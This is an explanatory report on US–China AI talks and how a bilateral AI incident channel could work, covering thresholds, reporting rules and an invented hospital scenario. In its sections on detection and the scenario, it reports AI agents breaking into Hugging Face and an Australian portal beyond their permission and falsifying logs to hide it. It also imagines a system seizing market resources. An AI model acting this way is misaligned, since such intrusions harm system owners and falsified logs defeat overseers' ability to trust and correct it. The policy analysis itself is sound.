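# The scope of US–China AI talks: incident communication only, or wider rules and global governance

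## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have held official talks on artificial intelligence, on and off, since 2023. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), and each government sees the other as its main rival in the field. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, lists among the dangers they share the hacking of infrastructure, the use of AI to help build biological weapons, and AI agents that act outside anyone's control.

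Chinese president Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced that they had agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The quotations come from the official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House published closely matching wording.

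The sentence about the channel covers only AI incidents, which in ordinary use are events in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm through malfunction, loss of control or misuse. An incident channel is a standing line between the two governments for warning of, asking about and explaining such events. The sentence about the dialogue is much broader, since almost any question about AI concerns a risk or a benefit. Officials could use the dialogue only to set up the channel, or they could go on to shared rules, meaning commitments by the two countries about how they develop, test or use AI. They could also use it to prepare global governance, meaning rules, standards or institutions open to many countries, such as those of the United Nations. American and Chinese officials, and members of Congress, disagree about which of these the talks are for, and each camp can cite parts of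 the record since 2023.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping put AI on the official agenda when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout (archived by The American Presidency Project), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported only an agreement to start talks, without giving their purpose. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the outcome "a modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one because it listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics.

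The incident channel was also discussed at Woodside, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two capitals needed a "red phone" for AI emergencies, according to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times report. If the report is right, the Chinese side favoured a channel almost three years before the governments agreed to one.

In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the first round of AI talks, which VOV World's *China, US reach five-point consensus following Wang-Blinken meeting* lists among the points of agreement. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese readout, which lists the participants. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China, with officials from the science, planning, industry and internet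 agencies also attending. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council chaired for the United States.

At the first US–China AI dialogue, the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. The main restrictions were export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese officials also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules, which the Americans did not endorse.

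Four people who attended later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This is largely how the American side remembered the meeting two years later. The Chinese readout is more measured and describes both sides' views on risk and governance before the protest. The talks ended without a joint statement, a project or a rule, and the accounts do not really conflict on that.

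Sullivan thought the Chinese indifference was sincere. In his reading, Chinese policy aimed at spreading AI through the economy, so American talk of loss of control and misalignment (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) seemed abstract in Beijing. If he was right, there was little point in proposing rules on loss of control in 2024, because China did not think it needed them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, was doubtful. He pointed out that leaders of China's top labs complain openly about the shortage of computing power that keeps them behind, which would be odd if they had no interest in the frontier. On his view, the lack of interest may have been partly a bargaining position.

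Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI and took credit for co-sponsoring each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before.

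The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could honour it while running AI in early warning or communications. People have since described it more broadly. The Los Angeles Times, for example, presented it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The leaders also did not agree on a way for either side to verify that the other is keeping the commitment. Five months after Lima, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) still rated the outcomes of the talks as "modest".

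### The talks resume, May–September 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to keep the dialogue going but found little interest. For more than a year, the two governments mostly argued about chips. In April 2026, the White House science office raised a new complaint, accusing Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns.

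The American company Anthropic held back its model Mythos because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals, the Los Angeles Times reported, and shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May they began quietly exploring an emergency channel. A senior US official said the channel's form and formality were "yet to be determined".

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, and on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced in remarks published on gov.cn that the two governments would hold a dialogue on it. The White House had not formally announced anything by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which collected American officials' television remarks. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails between competitors, then said he wanted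 some. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Guo had described the aim more broadly, as improving the governance of AI for the common welfare of the international community.

In July, Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported plans for a September round of talks with Bessent leading the American delegation. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), grouped the AI dialogue with consultations on economic and trade issues and called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Trade negotiators were now leading the AI talks, which diplomats and security officials had run in Geneva two years earlier.

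Just before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Xi did not quite say the same at the White House. He spoke of a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control", AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of a year or more, it had no reason to "open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

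### The September texts, phrase by phrase

The two governments issued separate texts. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's official English list.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
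| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The statements differ slightly on whether the dialogue already existed. The White House described it as existing, while the Chinese government said the two sides had agreed to establish it. Both used the word "next", which implies that one exchange had already happened, most likely the New York meeting a few days before. The difference between "by November" and "in November" matters a little more, because a meeting held before November would satisfy only the first.

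Most commentary focused on the name. Trump dislikes "artificial" because to him it means fake, and the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not confirm this. A spokesperson said it "respects the US side's wording", according to a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials kept writing "AI". Taken literally, the two terms would give the channel different scopes. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a channel limited to it would not cover an ordinary model that knocked out a power grid. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a synonym for AI, so the difference is probably harmless for now, but a signed agreement on the channel would still have to settle it.

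Neither government defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP consulted in November, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. The governments also set no threshold for how serious an incident must be before one side is expected to notify the other. They did not say whether warnings are mandatory or voluntary, whether the channel covers military systems, or when it will open (the November date applies only to the dialogue). For the dialogue, they named no lead agency and no schedule beyond the next exchange.

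The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". People sometimes confuse this memorandum with the AI channel. Both are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. But the memorandum concerns the armed forces, and the list does not connect it with AI.

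### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said it aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, carried the same passage and Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction.

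Two details in the speech go beyond the September texts. Bessent described the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other to "serious" incidents, which is the closest any official has come to stating a notification threshold. He also named testing as a subject. Exchanging testing methods requires each government to tell the other something about how it checks its own companies' models, while a dialogue on risks and benefits could avoid testing. Still, Bessent was describing one government's expectation in a domestic speech, and he warned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

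Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. AI safety stayed on the agenda in Shenzhen despite the dispute over chips. According to the Americans, that dispute had displaced discussion of AI risk in Geneva.

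The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports this as Xi's own view, and says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The report does not mention the incident channel or military AI.

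The next day, back in Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions of the agreement. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would apply even to a drone choosing a target, which the second would allow if a person had ordered the operation. Even the second version is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement appeared in an official readout, while neither government has put this agreement in a written statement, and Bessent's interview is the only source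 for it.

Trump also promised "some joint guardrails, the two of us" at a press conference the same day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The promise was still a marked change for Trump, who in September had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. It came after technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Chinese state media reported the remark without confirming any agreement. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan interpreted American policy as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while keeping the technological lead.

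Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had also issued a declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, so the declaration would have been a natural place to address AI and nuclear weapons. But AI is not among its four points, as listed in HeadTopics' *Trump addresses Xi, Putin meeting after 'historic' trilateral summit* (2026).

### The missing November round, and Miami

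In the September texts, the two governments promised another exchange in or by November, but there is no public sign that officials held a separate meeting for it. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the Board of Trade, also a product of this year's summits, held its first session by video on 13 November and that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it. Most likely the leaders' meeting served as the AI exchange. The Korea Times had read the American text that way in September, and Bessent had said that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. The published results are Xi's sentence on human control, Bessent's account of the military understanding and Trump's promise of guardrails. They do not include a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or an opening date for the channel.

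Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting this year. The Chinese list of September outcomes mentions the G20 only as an event that each side will help the other to host and attend. Nothing in the September texts or in the accounts of Shenzhen commits the leaders to putting AI on the agenda in Miami. Trade is more pressing, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

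### Four rungs of scope

The talks have four possible aims, listed here from least to most demanding for the two governments. An incident channel would require them to contact each other when something goes wrong. An exchange of testing practice would require them to describe how they examine models before release. Shared rules would bind their conduct, even if only politically. Global governance would require them to accept a process that other countries help to run. The dialogue is a forum in which officials can discuss any of these aims.

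| Rung | What the two sides have agreed | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | In both governments' written texts; no operating details |
| Exchange of testing practice | Nothing jointly; Bessent expects it (November 2026) | One speech by one side |
| Shared rules | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | In a written readout; no verification |
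| Shared rules | Human involvement in major military operations (November 2026) | Bessent's spoken account only |
| Shared rules | "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's announcement; no content yet |
| Global governance | Co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions on AI (2024) | General Assembly resolutions, which do not bind states |

The two governments reached broad agreements before narrow ones. They supported each other's resolutions at the United Nations and made the nuclear statement in 2024, before they had agreed on a telephone line, which is still not known to be working. The simplest explanation is that a sentence about nuclear weapons or a vote in New York requires no office, staff or disclosure, while even a modest channel needs all three. A broader agreement is therefore not necessarily harder to reach or more consequential. The leaders have already made statements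 that go beyond incidents, which complicates the case for limiting the talks to them. But those statements rest on one sentence in a readout, one television interview and a promise of future guardrails, which gives supporters of shared rules little to build on.

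## How an AI incident channel would work

The incident channel has the firmest written basis of anything in the talks, but neither government has published a design for it. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a means of communication, well short of a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). In November he said that each country would promptly notify the other about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement does not specify what information each side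 would have to share.

Any such channel would need roughly these steps. A developer notices that one of its systems has done something dangerous and tells its own government. Officials there decide whether the event is serious enough to report to the other country and, if so, send a message. The other government checks the message against what it can observe itself and replies. Later, the two governments review the case together. A government cannot pass on a warning it never received, so the later steps depend on the developer noticing and reporting the event.

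### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

The fullest public design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
2. routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and domestic governance
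3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing it

A coordinating group, led by appointed representatives of the two governments, would oversee subgroups with their own lead agencies. The subgroups would bring together technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. The governments would introduce the structure in phases. Godek and Elmgren adapted the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They concluded from this and similar precedents that a dialogue lasts if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

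Emergency messaging is only one of the four functions. The others cover preparation and follow-up, and the shared definitions probably matter most in practice. Two officials on an emergency call will lose time if one reports a "loss of control" and the other takes that to mean an ordinary software fault.

Karson Elmgren had already proposed a more limited channel after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, proposed a voluntary line for sharing factual, technical information about incidents, with no enforceable commitments. Officials would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI governance. They would use it regularly for ordinary exchanges so that it worked in an emergency. Elmgren and Koh argued that the existing lines are too slow and lack people who understand AI. The Defense Telephone Link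 between the two militaries, for example, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They also wanted civilian agencies to run the line, because military channels are more likely to close during a political dispute.

The later proposal gives the armed forces a larger role. Its subgroups include military cybersecurity representatives, and the existing defence communication lines would cover military AI in the physical world. The change makes sense because an intrusion by an AI agent can look like the work of a foreign military. But it also means that a dispute over Taiwan, for example, could disrupt more of the structure.

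### Noticing the event

An incident in 2026 shows how hard detection is. In mid-July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. The US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents did this during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The intrusion went undetected for about a week, according to timelines from OpenAI and independent investigators reported in The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*. The agents acted on their own, but *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reported that analysts also blamed people, because OpenAI had not used a fully isolated test environment.

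The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the safeguards OpenAI normally builds into its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. it got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out this timeline, using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian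 parliament.

The breach went unnoticed for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI found it only by going back through old records. A company that keeps poor records, or whose agents alter them, might never find a breach. Companies could also report too much, because a filter that searches billions of runs for signs of a break-in will pick up many harmless ones. If companies pass them all on, officials will stop reading them.

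### Telling a government

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

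The prime minister's office learned of the agent's break-in about three months after it happened, and Australian agencies account for only nine days of that delay. A direct line between heads of government would have saved very little time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and about the choice of a public mailbox. But any company in OpenAI's place would have faced the same pressures. The government later warned of legal consequences, and a company that expects them has reason to check its facts slowly and have lawyers read every sentence.

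Rules on reporting can change those incentives. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices that designers of such rules have to make, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can remain anonymous and what the authorities do with a report. Legislators and regulators in the United States, China and the European Union have made different choices and set very different reporting deadlines.

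| Jurisdiction | Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure, after a major cyber incident | 72 hours, from a start date that the Act leaves to a final rule |
| California | SB 53, 2025 | Developers of frontier models, after a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
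| New York | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Large developers of frontier models, after a safety incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| China | National measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, after incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |
| European Union | NIS2 Directive, 2022 | Essential services, including hospitals, after a significant cyber incident | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
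| European Union | Code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Developers that signed the code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach, including theft of a model; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The cybersecurity rules require the organisation whose network is harmed to report an incident, while the AI rules require the developer to report it. If a model from one country damages a network in another, the two duties fall on organisations in different countries. A Chinese hospital may have one hour to report, while the Californian developer has 15 days from when it discovers the incident. If California's limit had applied to the Medicare breach, the deadline would have been around 27 August, two months after the event but two weeks before OpenAI's email.

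That limit probably did not apply, because the Californian definition of an incident is narrow. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the theft of a model counts under SB 53 only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They found only one trigger in the Californian and EU definitions that does not require confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Agents that falsified their developer's logs to hide a break-in might meet that test, which could start the reporting deadline even though the break-in itself did not.

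None of these rules requires Washington or Beijing to tell the other anything. The federal law in the table covers cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and New York and California each wrote their own rules for AI developers. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agreed that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but thought waiting for it to mature would take too long. They are probably right, because the governments can name contacts and agree on definitions while they write the domestic rules. Until those rules exist, though, the channel will carry only what companies choose to disclose.

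### Deciding what is serious enough

Once a report reaches the government, officials have to judge it against the notification threshold. Analysts have suggested several:

- Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, for instance when an AI system launches a cyberattack by accident and a hospital has to close.
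- His colleague Melanie Sisson did not name a level of harm but divided incidents by cause, into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she said, word should quickly reach both leaders.
- Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggested warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, and about any autonomous action that the other side could mistake for an attack.

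Elmgren and Koh's definition is stricter than Triolo's. They describe an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

The proposals give different results for the same event. The table below applies them to a quiet break-in like the one at the Medicare portal, if the portal had been Chinese, and to an intrusion that forces a Chinese hospital to turn off its systems.

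| Proposed trigger | Quiet break-in | Hospital systems down |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Yes |
| A national security event (Bessent's September proposal) | Probably not | Arguable |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | If the danger to patients is wide enough |
| An action that the other side could mistake for an attack (Tom's Hardware) | Possibly | Yes |

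Only Triolo's test clearly covers both cases. It would also produce far more messages than the other tests, because AI agents already enter systems they should not. The Tribune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed such incidents.

A catastrophe-level threshold would be easier to agree on, because California and the Chinese disaster authorities already use numbers of roughly the same size. California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as starting at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which is consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. But the Medicare breach did not come close to that level, nor, on the public evidence, did the Hugging Face intrusion, so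 a channel with this threshold would not have been used in either case.

Gomez and colleagues tested a more elaborate method on ten cases, some real and some constructed. Officials would work through eight criteria and then escalate the incident, issue a lower-level alert or discard it. Three kinds of event call for immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. This rule is based on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, including smallpox, that countries must report even if there is only one case. The test resulted in five escalations, two alerts and three discarded cases.

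The discarded cases included an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, which the researchers had classed as a near miss, and a case of military AI targeting, which was out of scope. The misaligned autonomous agent in their set led only to an alert. Because such borderline cases are common, a companion article, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, treats near misses as grounds for an alert if they reveal a risk that other developers or countries share. A US–China channel could use the same two levels, with officials exchanging alerts at their regular meetings and reserving the emergency line for escalations.

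To apply the criteria, officials need staff who can evaluate a model and set a threshold, and the authority to act on the result. Without agencies that can do this, a leaders' agreement "produces a channel rather than a process", in the words of Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

### The message, the reply and the review

A first message could be short, because the other government mainly needs to know when the event happened, which systems it touched, whether it is still going on, whether a person ordered it and whom to call. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard form from existing work, including the common reporting framework for AI incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The sender would not need to explain how the agents got in or what else the model can do.

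Even a short message can give secrets away. A warning about an unreleased model reveals that the model exists and that it can break into a certain kind of network. A question can be just as revealing, because it shows what the asking government's investigators can detect. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The channel could also go unused. Chinese officials have left earlier hotlines unanswered in a crisis, and nothing would force either side to use a voluntary line, so the absence of a warning would not mean that nothing had happened. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considered such a mechanism within easy reach for both countries but doubted that they would use it effectively.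 He also noted that private companies were missing from the plan. Both of the 2026 incidents began inside a private company.

A government that had ordered an intrusion could also use the channel to falsely blame a runaway AI agent, and the other side would have little way to check. Elmgren and Koh would keep questions of blame out of the channel and handle attacks attributed to a state outside it. That would keep the conversation factual, but the receiving government would still have to compare the message with its own records to judge whether it was true. A message that gives exact times and affected systems is therefore much more useful than a general assurance.

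Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought the channel could work without strategic trust, as long as both sides acknowledged shared vulnerabilities. He told The Straits Times that named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is the main danger. Clarifying facts requires much less than establishing guilt, and a government could do it even if it suspected the other side of lying.

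The review comes last and requires the most from the side whose model caused the event. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, demanded complete records so that independent researchers could investigate. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the intrusion with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. A Chinese hospital could reasonably make the same demand, but the records of an unreleased American model are the kind of material Washington least wants Beijing to have. A partial remedy is to follow aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues cite this practice as a precedent for AI. It would make companies more willing to share what went wrong, but their records would be just as sensitive.

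### A Chinese hospital, hour by hour

The following invented case draws on the two real ones. During testing at a US developer, agents built on an American model break into the network of a Chinese hospital group while searching for medical data.

| Hour | What happens | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents enter the hospital network and alter its logs to hide their activity. | Nobody at the developer notices. |
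| 5 | Hospital staff find that the prescription system has stopped working, and disconnect it. | Staff treat it as an ordinary fault. |
| 6 | The hospital reports to the Chinese authorities within the one-hour limit for critical infrastructure. | Managers delay because they fear blame. |
| 9 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in the United States. | They conclude that the US government attacked a hospital. |
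| 10 | Beijing asks through the channel whether Washington knows anything, and gives times and server addresses. | Beijing keeps quiet, to hide what its investigators can see. |
| 11 | Washington confirms that it has the question and says that it does not yet know the answer. | An official denies American involvement before checking. |
| 11–30 | US officials ask developers to search their records for those times and addresses. | No company has a duty to answer within hours. |
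| 30 | One developer finds a match and stops the agents. | Its records are incomplete. |
| 32 | Washington tells Beijing that a model under test caused the intrusion, that no person ordered it and that the agents have stopped. It lists the systems they entered. | The message reveals too much about the model, or too little for Beijing to check. |
| 40 | Chinese investigators compare the list with the hospital's records. | The altered logs contradict the American account, and a true message looks false. |
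| 72 | The two governments agree on the basic facts and on what to publish. | The company or a newspaper publishes first. |
| Weeks later | Officials and engineers from both sides review the case. | The developer withholds its records. |

In this version, Beijing knows about the event a full day before Washington does, so the first message is a question from Beijing, the injured side. Bessent described the channel as a way to send notices about one's own models, which assumes that the government of the country that built the model will know first. The channel therefore also needs a procedure for inquiries, with an expected time for the first reply. The reply at hour 11 contains no information about the intrusion, but it may be the most useful message in the exchange, because Beijing learns that Washington is looking into the event before Chinese leaders have decided how to respond. The Defense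 Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, so the same conversation could not start there until hour 58.

The timeline for hours 11 to 30 is optimistic. OpenAI needed about a week to detect the Hugging Face intrusion and almost eight weeks to find the Medicare one. A developer that already has a time and an address can search much faster, but only if it has kept the records and has someone on duty to check them. The race to publish is realistic. Emails in the Australian case show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

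If the agents only read files, nothing stops working at hour 5, so the hospital has nothing to report and Beijing has nothing to ask about. Only the developer's own search could find the break-in. On the Australian timetable, the developer's email would arrive at about hour 2,000. The risk of a military misunderstanding would have passed by then, but the notice would still help the hospital fix the weakness. Under Chan's threshold, or Elmgren and Koh's, the two governments would never need to discuss the break-in.

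### What the word "incident" lets in

The definition of "incident" also determines which subjects the two governments would have to discuss. Each case below is borderline under the word's ordinary meaning (malfunction, loss of control or misuse).

Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the theft of a model's weights calls for immediate escalation, because the thief may have copied the model many times before anyone confirms harm. Elmgren and Koh would have the channel cover theft by third parties but not attacks attributed to a state. But a company that has just discovered a theft rarely knows who did it, and the other government is one of the suspects. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a December Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. If Chinese agents were responsible, China would learn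 from an American warning only that the US had noticed the theft. If a criminal group was responsible, both countries would be in danger, and a delay while investigators identified the thief could be harmful.

A broad reading of "stolen" would widen the talks further. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless, The Straits Times reported. If American officials treated each campaign as the theft of a model, the incident channel would become another place to argue about intellectual property, and Chinese officials would have good reason to stop answering.

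It is unclear which government should report a deliberate attack by a third party. If a criminal gang in another country used a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack American power companies, Beijing would have to notify Washington under Bessent's November wording, which covers each country's own models, even though it might know nothing about the attack. The Tom's Hardware version, which covers rogue AI anywhere in the world, would require whichever government saw the attack first to warn the other. That is more useful, but it depends on intelligence that both governments guard closely. Stanciuc noted a Nikkei report that the American side wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. If the channel included deliberate attacks, officials would soon have to discuss such sharing, and probably joint police work too.

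A market crash is harder to recognise as an AI incident. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl (2024), a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, imagined a version in which a highly advanced system at a third country's leading laboratory begins to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and tries to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China learns of it, and the two powers may have only minutes to act. The cause in this scenario is a single system, which someone can identify and perhaps switch off.

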